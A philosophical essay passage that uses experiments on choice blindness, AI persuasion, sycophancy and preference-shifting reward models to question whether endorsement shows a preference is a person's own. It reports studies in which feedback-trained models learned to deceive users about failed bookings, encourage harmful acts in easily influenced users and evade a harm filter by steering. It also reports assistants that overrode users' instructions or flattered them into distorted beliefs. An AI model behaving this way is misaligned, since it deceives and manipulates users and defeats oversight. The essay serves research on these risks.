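An official who annuls the tenant's lease has to set aside the tenant's approval of it. How much weight that approval deserves depends partly on how easily somebody else could have produced it. Mill thought Victorian parents had produced this kind of approval in their daughters, but the parents had years to do it and Mill had no comparison group. Psychologists have since got people to defend views they had rejected a few minutes earlier, and other researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's opinions.

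These studies do not all measure the same thing, and it helps to keep four outcomes apart:

1. a person's attitude changes;
2. the person states the new attitude as their own, or defends it;
3. the person knows what changed it;
4. the person keeps it after learning what changed it.

Defending an attitude is weaker than endorsing it in Frankfurt's sense, since someone can argue for a tax without asking whether they want to be moved by their belief in it. Awareness of an influence matters because people rarely object to one they haven't noticed. The best evidence for applying Christman's test of non-alienation would come from telling people how they acquired an attitude and seeing whether they keep it.

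### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs down and slid one across the table, and on some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected.

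Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of the trials in which the faces were swapped (46 of 354). The figure rose to at most 26 per cent when it included everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed. Even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, people noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps as they happened.

Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde might praise the substitute's dark hair. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, which suggests that some of the first preference remained. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

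Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea on moral views, which most people care about more than they care which of two strangers is better looking. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale would turn back and find their own mark agreeing that governments should. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

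Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Three raters judged the transcripts without knowing which side each speaker had originally taken. All three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

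Some participants may have noticed the trick and kept quiet out of politeness. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people that there was no hurry and the experimenters had no moral agenda. Correcting an answer was also easy, since ticking the wrong box is a common mistake. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, showed how the trick worked, and counted as aware anyone who then said they had felt something was odd. That procedure seems more likely to overstate awareness than understate it.

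A more serious objection is that the participants had no settled views to begin with, so the trick did not replace anything. Hall and colleagues resist this because it would mean that about half of the people they met had no real opinion on some of the most prominent moral disputes in Sweden. But even if the objection is correct, endorsement is not good evidence of where a view came from. The participants sincerely defended either the opposite of their settled views or views they had never held, and in both cases an observer who heard only the defence would have been wrong about the view's origin.

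One explanation is that people learn about their own attitudes partly from records of what they have said. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments of this kind. Participants corrected 12 per cent of the altered answers in one, which changed a paper survey by sleight of hand, and 41 per cent in the other, which used a computer. People rarely suspect that a paper survey has been altered, so participants may have reasoned that the marks were theirs and must show what they thought, whereas people know that computers malfunction. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, anyone who keeps a trusted record of what a person has said has some power over what that person will later defend.

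Both the face experiment and the moral survey measured what people said in defence of a view and whether they noticed the trick, but not whether the new view lasted after the conversation.

### The same views a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 140 and 232 people, recruited mainly on a Swedish university campus. Participants marked their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet, using a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter went over four answers with them, including those two. Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the other half also had to explain it. Everyone could change an answer at any time by pressing a button.

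Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They then completed paper surveys that included the same proposals, one a few minutes later and another about a week later. When they had accepted an alteration, their answer a few minutes later was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one in 73 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. A week later the figures were 41 and 47 per cent, compared with 12 and 17 per cent for unaltered answers.

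Those comparisons somewhat exaggerate the trick's effect. People were more likely to accept an alteration when they had been less confident of their original answer, and such answers may be less stable anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is safer, because the software chose at random which to alter. On that comparison, the trick moved answers by about 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These shifts are much smaller than a reversal, but the trick took only a few minutes and involved no arguments.

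Strandberg and colleagues emphasise the role of participants' explanations. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had to give reasons for it moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. This fits the idea that people persuade themselves by arguing. But participants who had to explain also corrected more of the alterations, 53 per cent against 44 in the first experiment, so those who still accepted them may have had weaker views from the start. Across all altered answers, having to explain made no statistically clear difference. Talking for longer about an accepted answer did not reliably increase the change either.

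*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that preferences in that study shifted shortly after a swap but showed no effect a week later. The effect may last longer for political proposals because people can find reasons for them and later remember the reasons.

Strandberg and colleagues therefore measured three of the four outcomes: a changed attitude, a stated defence of it, and whether people noticed the alteration. They did not measure whether anyone kept the new view after learning about the trick, because they revealed it only after the last survey. The change was still present a week later, which shows that an attitude can last when nobody has told the person where it came from, as the tenant's deference has.

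### Persuasion by conversation

An AI system can try to change people's views by arguing with them, whereas a conjuror has to deceive them about their own past answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

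The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with two groups of human persuaders. Randomly chosen laypeople moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points, and the AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than they did. The second group was the most persuasive laypeople, selected through a four-round elimination tournament. They moved opinions by 7.2 points, and the AI still beat them by 5.6.

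None of this yet shows that the new opinions are not people's own. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, more so than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. If someone supports a rail project because a model told them truthfully what it would cost, the model has not bypassed their judgement, just as the landlord did not bypass the tenant's by showing him his accounts.

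Most claims were accurate, but the instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations the researchers identified, a model made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

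If the landlord's assistant spoke to the tenant in that way, the tenant would hear six or seven falsehoods about repair costs. She might weigh everything she heard sensibly and still agree to pay too much. Whether this bypasses her judgement depends on whether her capacity to assess her attitudes includes access to true information. Mele's theory mentions identifying with values on the basis of *informed* reflection, so it could count against the landlord, while a test of only how well she reasoned would not.

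It is also unclear how much the falsehoods contributed to the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than whether they were false. A persuader who wants agreement therefore may not need to lie, but has little reason to check whether the claims are true.

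Hackenburg and colleagues measured how attitudes changed and how long some of the changes lasted. Their participants rated policy statements, and a higher rating is not evidence that someone would defend the policy to a friend or want to be the sort of person who supports it. Participants also had a reason to keep talking, and the researchers question how many people would willingly have long, factual political conversations with a machine in everyday life.

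### Writing with an assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. A separate group of 500 judges read the posts and found that the assistant's slant had affected what people wrote. It also affected the writers' answers to a later survey.

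This design is closer to choice blindness than to debate. The writers produced a statement of opinion that was partly someone else's, and their attitudes then moved towards it. The design measures both a change in attitude and a kind of stated endorsement, since the post presents the opinion as the writer's. But accepting a suggested phrase is weak endorsement, and a writer may do it just to finish sooner. The shift in the later survey is better evidence that some writers had adopted the opinion.

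The average shift does not show whether writers noticed what was happening. *Reactive Writers* (2026) looked into this by interviewing 19 people about particular sentences as they watched replays of their own sessions with an opinionated assistant. Such interviews can explore where an idea came from while the writer watches it appear. But the evidence is still the writer's own account, and Johansson's participants gave fluent accounts of choices they had never made.

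Removing the bias would be difficult. *Reactive Writers* points out that models presented as neutral still have systematic political and moral leanings, and that any assistant has to suggest some arguments and examples and leave out others. Teachers are in the same position, and nobody thinks this makes all teaching indoctrination. The writers could better judge for themselves if they could see which arguments the assistant tended to leave out.

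An assistant can also change what someone does without changing what they want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that use past conversations with a user to resist or alter a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant wrote a letter of suspension when told to cancel. Of the participants who used that version, 75 per cent sent the letter. Eleven of those who sent it said their final preference was to cancel.

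Those eleven sent a letter that contradicted their own stated decision, much as Johansson's participants accepted the wrong photograph. They failed to carry out an intention, which does not show that the assistant had produced a new one. The others who sent the letter may have changed their minds, but sending it does not alone show that they did. When the assistant instead resisted the instruction openly, participants had a refusal they could object to. Fewer of them completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

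### Telling people that a machine wrote it

If people don't notice an influence, one possible remedy is to tell them about it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version of this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model was the author, others that a human policy expert was, and the rest saw no label.

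The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written did not significantly change that effect. The estimated difference between labelled and unlabelled messages was about a tenth of a point, though the true difference could plausibly be up to about two points in either direction. Of those told that an AI had written the message, 94.6 per cent believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on whether people thought the message accurate or intended to share it.

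Earlier results were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. The results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. A reader can rate an AI's argument as unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it. In one study in the survey, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions about the policy before and after reading, which is better evidence of persuasion than readers' ratings of the argument.

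These results do not show that disclosure never works. The label appeared with the message, so they don't show whether people would give up an attitude they had already formed. The label also disclosed very little. Readers learned that a machine wrote the message, but not who asked for it, what that person wanted, or which evidence the machine left out. Williams's tenants, by contrast, learn an explanation for their teachers' confidence that does not require the lesson to be true.

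Ignoring the label may have been reasonable. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, asked for messages based on evidence, and corrected any factual errors. An accurate and relevant argument is no worse for having come from a machine, and someone who keeps an opinion for that reason may well have reflected on its history. A more telling experiment would use messages that concealed something that would give readers a reason to reconsider.

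### Assistants that take the user's side

Flattery can produce endorsement without changing anyone's mind. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Yang describes earlier work in which models affirmed whichever side of a conflict the user presented, so two people in a quarrel could consult the same model and each be told they were right.

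The tenant who has begun to doubt her deference to the landlord might tell the assistant about a quarrel over the rent and ask whether she was wrong to complain. If the assistant responds to her guilty tone by telling her that her respect does her credit, she may stop doubting her deference. Her desire to defer would be unchanged, but she would now be wholehearted about it, which on Frankfurt's account makes the desire more fully her own. If she had sounded angry, the same assistant might have made her wholehearted about her anger.

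Some experimental evidence suggests that sycophancy makes people more sure of themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of real conflicts between people by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which found that sycophantic models made users less willing to repair the relationship. This change in intention fits the idea that users had become more attached to their own side, but it doesn't show whether they would have stayed attached after learning that the model would have flattered the other party too.

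### One and a half million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied behaviour outside the laboratory by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, and the other two authors had university or research-group affiliations. Anthropic has an interest in how its product appears, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. However, the researchers published their instructions for classifying the conversations, so other companies could repeat the analysis, and several of the findings are unflattering.

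They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. This is close to a procedural account. They say that people have to discover their values for themselves, and they give no list of good ones. They also deny that deferring to someone is disempowering in itself, as Dworkin does in his example of the novice who chooses convent life.

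A transcript seldom reveals a person's authentic values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions. In the paper's comparison, a doctor has similar potential over every patient but does harm only by acting against what the patient cares about. A high rate of potential disempowerment is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not show how many people lost control.

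Two versions of Claude read the conversations, and no human did. One filtered out the irrelevant conversations, and the other, a stronger version, rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and the paper warns against treating its figures as precise.

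Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were less common, but each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Risk also varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

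In most of the worrying conversations, users asked the assistant to tell them whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write next, and they seldom objected to the answer. In the groups of conversations about moral judgements, the assistant called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without first helping users work out what they valued. These users came back voluntarily, whereas the landlord's school had to punish questions to obtain deference.

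### False beliefs, regretted messages and approval

The authors also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or other unreal events. Some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief and no regret.

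This is evidence of a changed or strengthened belief and of stated endorsement. It also suggests that most of these users didn't recognise what had happened. But many had probably brought an early version of the belief to the conversation, since users usually voiced a suspicion, had it confirmed and then enlarged it. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many would have reached the same conclusion alone or with the help of a credulous friend. Nobody had told them how readily the assistant agreed with people, so their continued belief doesn't show how they would have responded to learning this.

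In another group of about 50 conversations, users regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, often to a lover, a former partner or a relative. The reported phrases include "it wasn't me". Frankfurt's unwilling addict also says that a force other than his own moved him, but he says so while taking the drug. These users had generally accepted the wording and sent the messages, then disowned them afterwards.

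The users' regret is the closest the study comes to Christman's test, because they disowned the words knowing where they had come from. But it is hard to interpret, because many of the messages had led to a rejection or a quarrel, and a person whose message has gone badly has a motive to say that somebody else wrote it. A better test of authenticity would be whether users also disowned the messages that worked.

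The study found no case in its 1.5 million conversations in which the assistant had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgement. It rightly does not treat this as reassuring, because its method could find such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who had completely adopted the assistant's moral opinions would not recognise any harm, so the method would miss exactly the cases that matter most to Lukes.

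To find out what users thought of these conversations, the study used a separate collection of more than half a million that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than the average, for all three kinds of risk. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where the classifier found that actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. This second collection therefore did contain signs of distorted value judgements, but according to the paper, those signs often included regret. Users who already regretted what they had done would naturally give low ratings.

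A thumbs-up shows that a person approved of a conversation, and perhaps of the help it gave, but not that they endorse a belief they acquired there. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. There was also no way to compare these ratings with what the same users would have given a more cautious answer. Still, if users had found the risky conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have shown some sign of it. The result matters partly because developers use people's approval to train assistants.

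### What a test of endorsement would need

Hall's participants explained why the state should be allowed to read e-mail, but the experimenters did not ask whether they *wanted* to hold that view or be moved by it. Strandberg, Hackenburg and Gallegos also asked about policies, not about people's attitudes to their own opinions. A participant who defends a view is probably willing to act on it, so these experiments make it more plausible that somebody could produce a second-order desire too, but they don't establish it. Opinions about e-mail may also be much easier to shift than devotion to one's family or religion, which years of habit and other people's expectations help to maintain.

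Strandberg and colleagues told everyone about the trick after the final survey. If they had then asked participants what they now thought of the proposal and whether they were content with that view, the answers would have helped show whether endorsement can be produced. If most had returned to their original answers, that would suggest that Christman's test can detect this sort of influence once people learn the facts. If most had kept the new answers and were content with them, the influence would have produced an attitude that people endorsed even after learning how they came to hold it.

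Researchers would have to design the disclosure carefully. Participants might drop a view out of annoyance at the trick, as a pupil might give up the piano to spite a hateful teacher, or they might return to their first answer because they guess the experimenter wants them to. To check for this, researchers could give some participants a true history of their view and others an equally embarrassing false one. If both groups gave up the view equally often, they would be reacting to the embarrassment rather than to what had changed their minds.

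Persistence would also be ambiguous. A participant might keep the new view because the experiment had made them think of a good argument for it, or because they had grown attached to an argument they made up to explain an answer they never gave. Strandberg's two groups would help separate these explanations, since only one group had to give reasons. If the people who gave reasons were much more likely to keep the view after disclosure, researchers could ask independent judges how good the reasons were. But the judges would need a standard for good reasons, and a purely procedural test was supposed to leave that judgement to the person who holds the view.

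## Whether any test holds when the persuader aims at endorsement

The experimenters who altered survey answers or argued about policy wanted to change people's attitudes, and any endorsement that followed was a by-product. A persuader might instead aim for endorsement. The husbands Mill described did, because they preferred a willing wife to one who merely obeyed. The developer of an AI system may have a commercial reason to do the same, because people keep using what they approve of, and the developer can train the system on records of their approval. Anyone who then tests for endorsement is looking for what the persuader was trying to produce.

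### The argument from manufactured endorsement

The argument against relying on endorsement runs as follows:

1. Whether a preference passes a test of endorsement depends only on the person's state of mind.
2. A capable enough persuader can cause that state of mind by means that don't depend on the person's own judgement.
3. Some persuaders gain by causing it.
4. So where such a persuader has been at work, passing the test does not show that the preference is the person's own.

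Suppose that 50 of a tenant's 100 preferences are her own, and that she endorses 45 of those and 15 of the other 50. Three quarters of the 60 preferences she endorses are then her own, so her endorsement is fairly good evidence that a preference is her own. If a persuader raises the 15 to 45, only half of the 90 preferences she endorses are her own. That is the same share as among all her preferences, so her endorsement is no longer evidence that a preference is her own.

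Frankfurt would reject this use of numbers, because he thinks wholehearted endorsement *makes* a preference a person's own. On his account, the persuader has not faked anything. But then, as with the hypnotized tenant, endorsement is no evidence that the person is free of others' power.

The second premise goes beyond the evidence so far, which mostly concerns opinions rather than second-order desires. A weaker persuader would do less damage. If the tenant came to endorse 25 of the other preferences instead of 45, about 64 per cent of those she endorsed would still be her own.

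The argument also applies only to preferences that suit the persuader. If the landlord's assistant praises the tenant's deference for a year and she still wants to join a tenants' association, her endorsement of that wish is better evidence of autonomy than usual, because it survived pressure against it. A critic can therefore ask who gains from what she endorses without deciding what is good for her.

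Historical tests are harder for such a persuader to defeat. To defeat Christman's, the persuader would also have to make the tenant comfortable with how she came to have her preference, though that may not be hard for a company that gets to describe that history to her. Mele's test of bypassing depends on what happened to her, so the first premise is false for that test.

### Preferences that change while a system serves them

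A related problem arises in building AI systems that do what people want. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action in one state, moves with some probability to another, and receives a reward. Its policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if it gives the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

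Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change by adding a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, Rθ, and the system's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world. The value of a history is still the sum of the rewards at each step, but someone has to decide which θ to use in calculating them.

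In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob now scores this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score seeing more of them at +100. If we score each step by his preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories come to −100 + 100 + 100, or +100, which beats leaving him alone. The further ahead the system plans, the more it gains by converting him. Planning only one step ahead would keep the system from converting Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, whose harms come later.

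Suppose, similarly, that the tenant's assistant could leave her views about landlords alone, flatter her about her deference until she was proud of it, or teach her about leases and how other tenants live. At present she wants a quiet life, so she would mildly dislike the teaching and strongly dislike the flattery. The invented scores below show how she would rate each whole history from each of the three states of mind she could end up in.

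| What the assistant does | Score by her present preferences | Score by her preferences after flattery | Score by her preferences after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves her alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Flatters her** | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| **Teaches her** | −2 | −5 | +8 |

If we score each history by the preferences she ends up with, leaving her alone gets 0, teaching gets +8 and flattery gets +10. Flattery scores highest, although she would hate the idea both now and after the teaching.

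If we judge by her present preferences, leaving her alone is the best option. This rules out the flattery, but also the teaching and any other education whose value she can't yet see. Carroll and colleagues call this danger lock-in. If the landlord's school had already made her deferential, a system that served her initial preferences would preserve that deference.

A system that follows a person's initial preferences can even change that person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

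A more cautious rule is to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing in every preference state they could reach. Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. In the example, only leaving the tenant alone passes. Even if she did not object to the teaching now, it would fail because she would object to it after being flattered, although only the flattery could create that state of mind.

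If the rule is to add up the scores in each row, a persuader could satisfy it by producing stronger approval. With the current scores, teaching wins because it totals +1 and flattery totals −10. But if the flattery made her so enthusiastic that she scored it at +30 instead of +10, its total would rise to +10 and it would win.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such criteria and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of them judges everything by a single privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have without certain biases. This is very close to Lukes's real interests and raises the same question of who chooses the set.

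They also point out that the same scores can describe a very different case. Suppose a depressed man dreads a treatment and scores it at −10, but would score it at +10 once he had recovered. Most people would approve of the treatment and condemn the flattery, but no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish them. The two differ partly in how the change comes about, and their model cannot directly express a preference about that. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people whose moral judgements shift over time, similarly concludes that developers need to know how a change comes about before deciding whether their system should follow it.

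### A constraint of reflective endorsement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build a test of endorsement into a model of this kind. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied a person is, judging by their preferences at the end (θ_T), with the whole history of their dealings with a system (τ). It is high if the person would prefer some readily available revision of that history. A policy is admissible only if D stays below a chosen limit.

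One natural measure of the tenant's dissatisfaction is how much higher she would score the best alternative than the history she went through. After the flattery, she scores that history at +10 and the alternatives at 0 and −5, so her dissatisfaction is zero. It is also zero after the teaching, and if the assistant leaves her alone. All three histories satisfy the constraint, however strict the limit, because she ends each one approving of it.

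The constraint protects people only from incompetent persuaders. It would still exclude clumsy flattery that she came to resent, and it would count against an assistant that talked people into sending messages they regretted, as happened to some users of Claude.

Kanwal and Tran do not rely on it alone. On their proposal, a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being while also observing four other limits:

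1. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the person's preferences move, compared with some baseline.
3. *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors behind those preferences do not grow on average.
4. *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires a system that is unsure what the person wants to keep their options open.

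Bounded influence, which looks like the obvious defence, limits how much a preference changes, regardless of how it is changed. If flattery would move the tenant's preferences by 6 units and teaching by 8, a limit of 7 allows the flattery and forbids the teaching. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education could be what a human tutor would do, in which case the teaching might hardly count as a change. But anyone who picks that baseline has already decided that teaching is an acceptable influence. Kanwal and Tran also concede that measuring change against no intervention does not work where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination, as they plainly do in the landlord's village.

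The epistemic integrity test rules out flattery that relies on lies about the law or the rent. But it covers only factual errors, so an assistant could still pass while telling the tenant that deference is a virtue, or mentioning only those true facts that flatter the landlord. Flattery may do better than teaching on the inner coherence test. If the tenant already doubts her deference, flattery could end that inner conflict within a month, while teaching might make it worse for years.

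Empowerment is the most useful of the four tests. A tenant who understands her lease can still choose to defer, but one who has been flattered into deferring may no longer be able to consider anything else. However, Kanwal and Tran's version of the requirement gets stronger as the system becomes less certain of what the person wants. Someone flattered into wholehearted endorsement gives clear, consistent signals, so the requirement would be weakest for the people who most need it. Applying it regardless of certainty would fix this, though it would make things somewhat harder for people who really do want to commit themselves.

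The paper presents its constraints as one possible set and leaves the measures, limits and baseline open. According to the paper, once a model allows preferences to change, somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements.

### Training on approval

Experimental evidence suggests that training on approval can produce a manipulative system. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model, which its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. In another task, it told users that their travel bookings had succeeded when they had failed.

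In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and give it to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. A developer looking at average behaviour would have seen very little wrong, because the harm fell on the few users who were easiest to influence.

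Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model began steering users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter tested the influence itself rather than the user's approval, and training still produced steering that passed it.

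All the users were simulated, and the researchers gave some of them a tendency to reward harm. The experiments therefore show that training can find manipulative strategies if some users reward them, but not how many real people would.

A less extreme case followed in public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

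Sycophancy has other causes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth increased wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 when the user had stated a belief. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy arises mainly when models learn to predict text and imitate sample answers, before developers train them on people's preferences between replies.

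If that is right about assistants generally, the third premise matters less than it seems. An assistant could manufacture endorsement because flattery was common in the text it learned from, even if its developer never rewarded approval. That endorsement would be no better as evidence than if approval had been rewarded. But the developer could not solve the problem just by stopping training on ratings, and a critic could not assume that a flattering assistant had been rewarded for flattery.

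### Testing the influence instead of the person

A persuader can change what the tenant thinks, but it can't change what it has already done to her. A test of the influence therefore seems harder to defeat. Philosophers who write about manipulation have proposed several such tests.

One idea is that manipulation is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influencing people in a way they aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The philosopher Ben Colburn used a similar idea in 2011 to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences. He argued that a person with such a preference is *necessarily* unaware of what explains it. The fox in the fable, for example, could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because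 they were out of reach.

Secret flattery fails this test, but a persuader can pass by using methods that also work in the open. The encyclopedia's examples include nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people usually notice as they happen. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a person who had recognised a chatbot's flattery as manipulation and wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If the company told the tenant exactly how her assistant flattered her and she still craved the praise, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it would be odd to conclude that being told had made her deference her own.

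Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. According to the encyclopedia, this idea, taken literally, covers hypnosis but misses most ordinary manipulation, including guilt trips. If it means any influence that isn't rational, it covers even dressing smartly for an interview. Some philosophers say instead that manipulation makes people respond less well to reasons. That fits the flattered tenant, who may stop noticing good reasons to complain about her roof. But somebody then has to decide which reasons count, as with the attempts to define procedural independence.

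A third approach treats manipulation as trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. An assistant that makes the tenant proud of paying too much has also given her an unsuitable emotion. On Noggle's version, though, the ideals are the manipulator's own, so a landlord who sincerely thinks that tenants should be proud to defer has not tricked her. If the ideals are objective instead, a critic who calls this manipulation has to show that her deference is nothing to be proud of.

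All these accounts become harder to apply if manipulation requires an intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that social media algorithms may influence people badly without anyone intending it. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions at all. Each employee may be unable to foresee the result, and the claim that the algorithm has its own intentions is highly controversial.

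Graff considers a definition of manipulation by Jessica Pepp and colleagues that does not require intent. Under this definition, a feature of a system manipulates someone only if the system has that feature partly because it tends to influence people in that way. This fits training on approval well. If an assistant praises deference because praise earned good ratings from similar users, the influence explains the praise, whether or not anyone planned it. An assistant that picked up flattery from ordinary text would be a harder case.

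Graff objects that we often can't explain why a neural network does what it does. He proposes instead that an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to exposing tenants to asbestos, which is wrong even if we never learn whom it made ill. His test suits an investigator who can prove a pattern across thousands of users but can't prove anything about a particular user.

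The drawback is that we need an account of autonomy to know what is at risk. For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit their wider commitments. He deliberately leaves open whether any reason a person would accept after rational deliberation is a good one, or whether there are limits on what a good reason can be. A persuader who reshapes all of a person's commitments could also make that person's decisions fit them perfectly.

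### The European prohibition

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal test of influence. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system if:

1. it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. the objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. they therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
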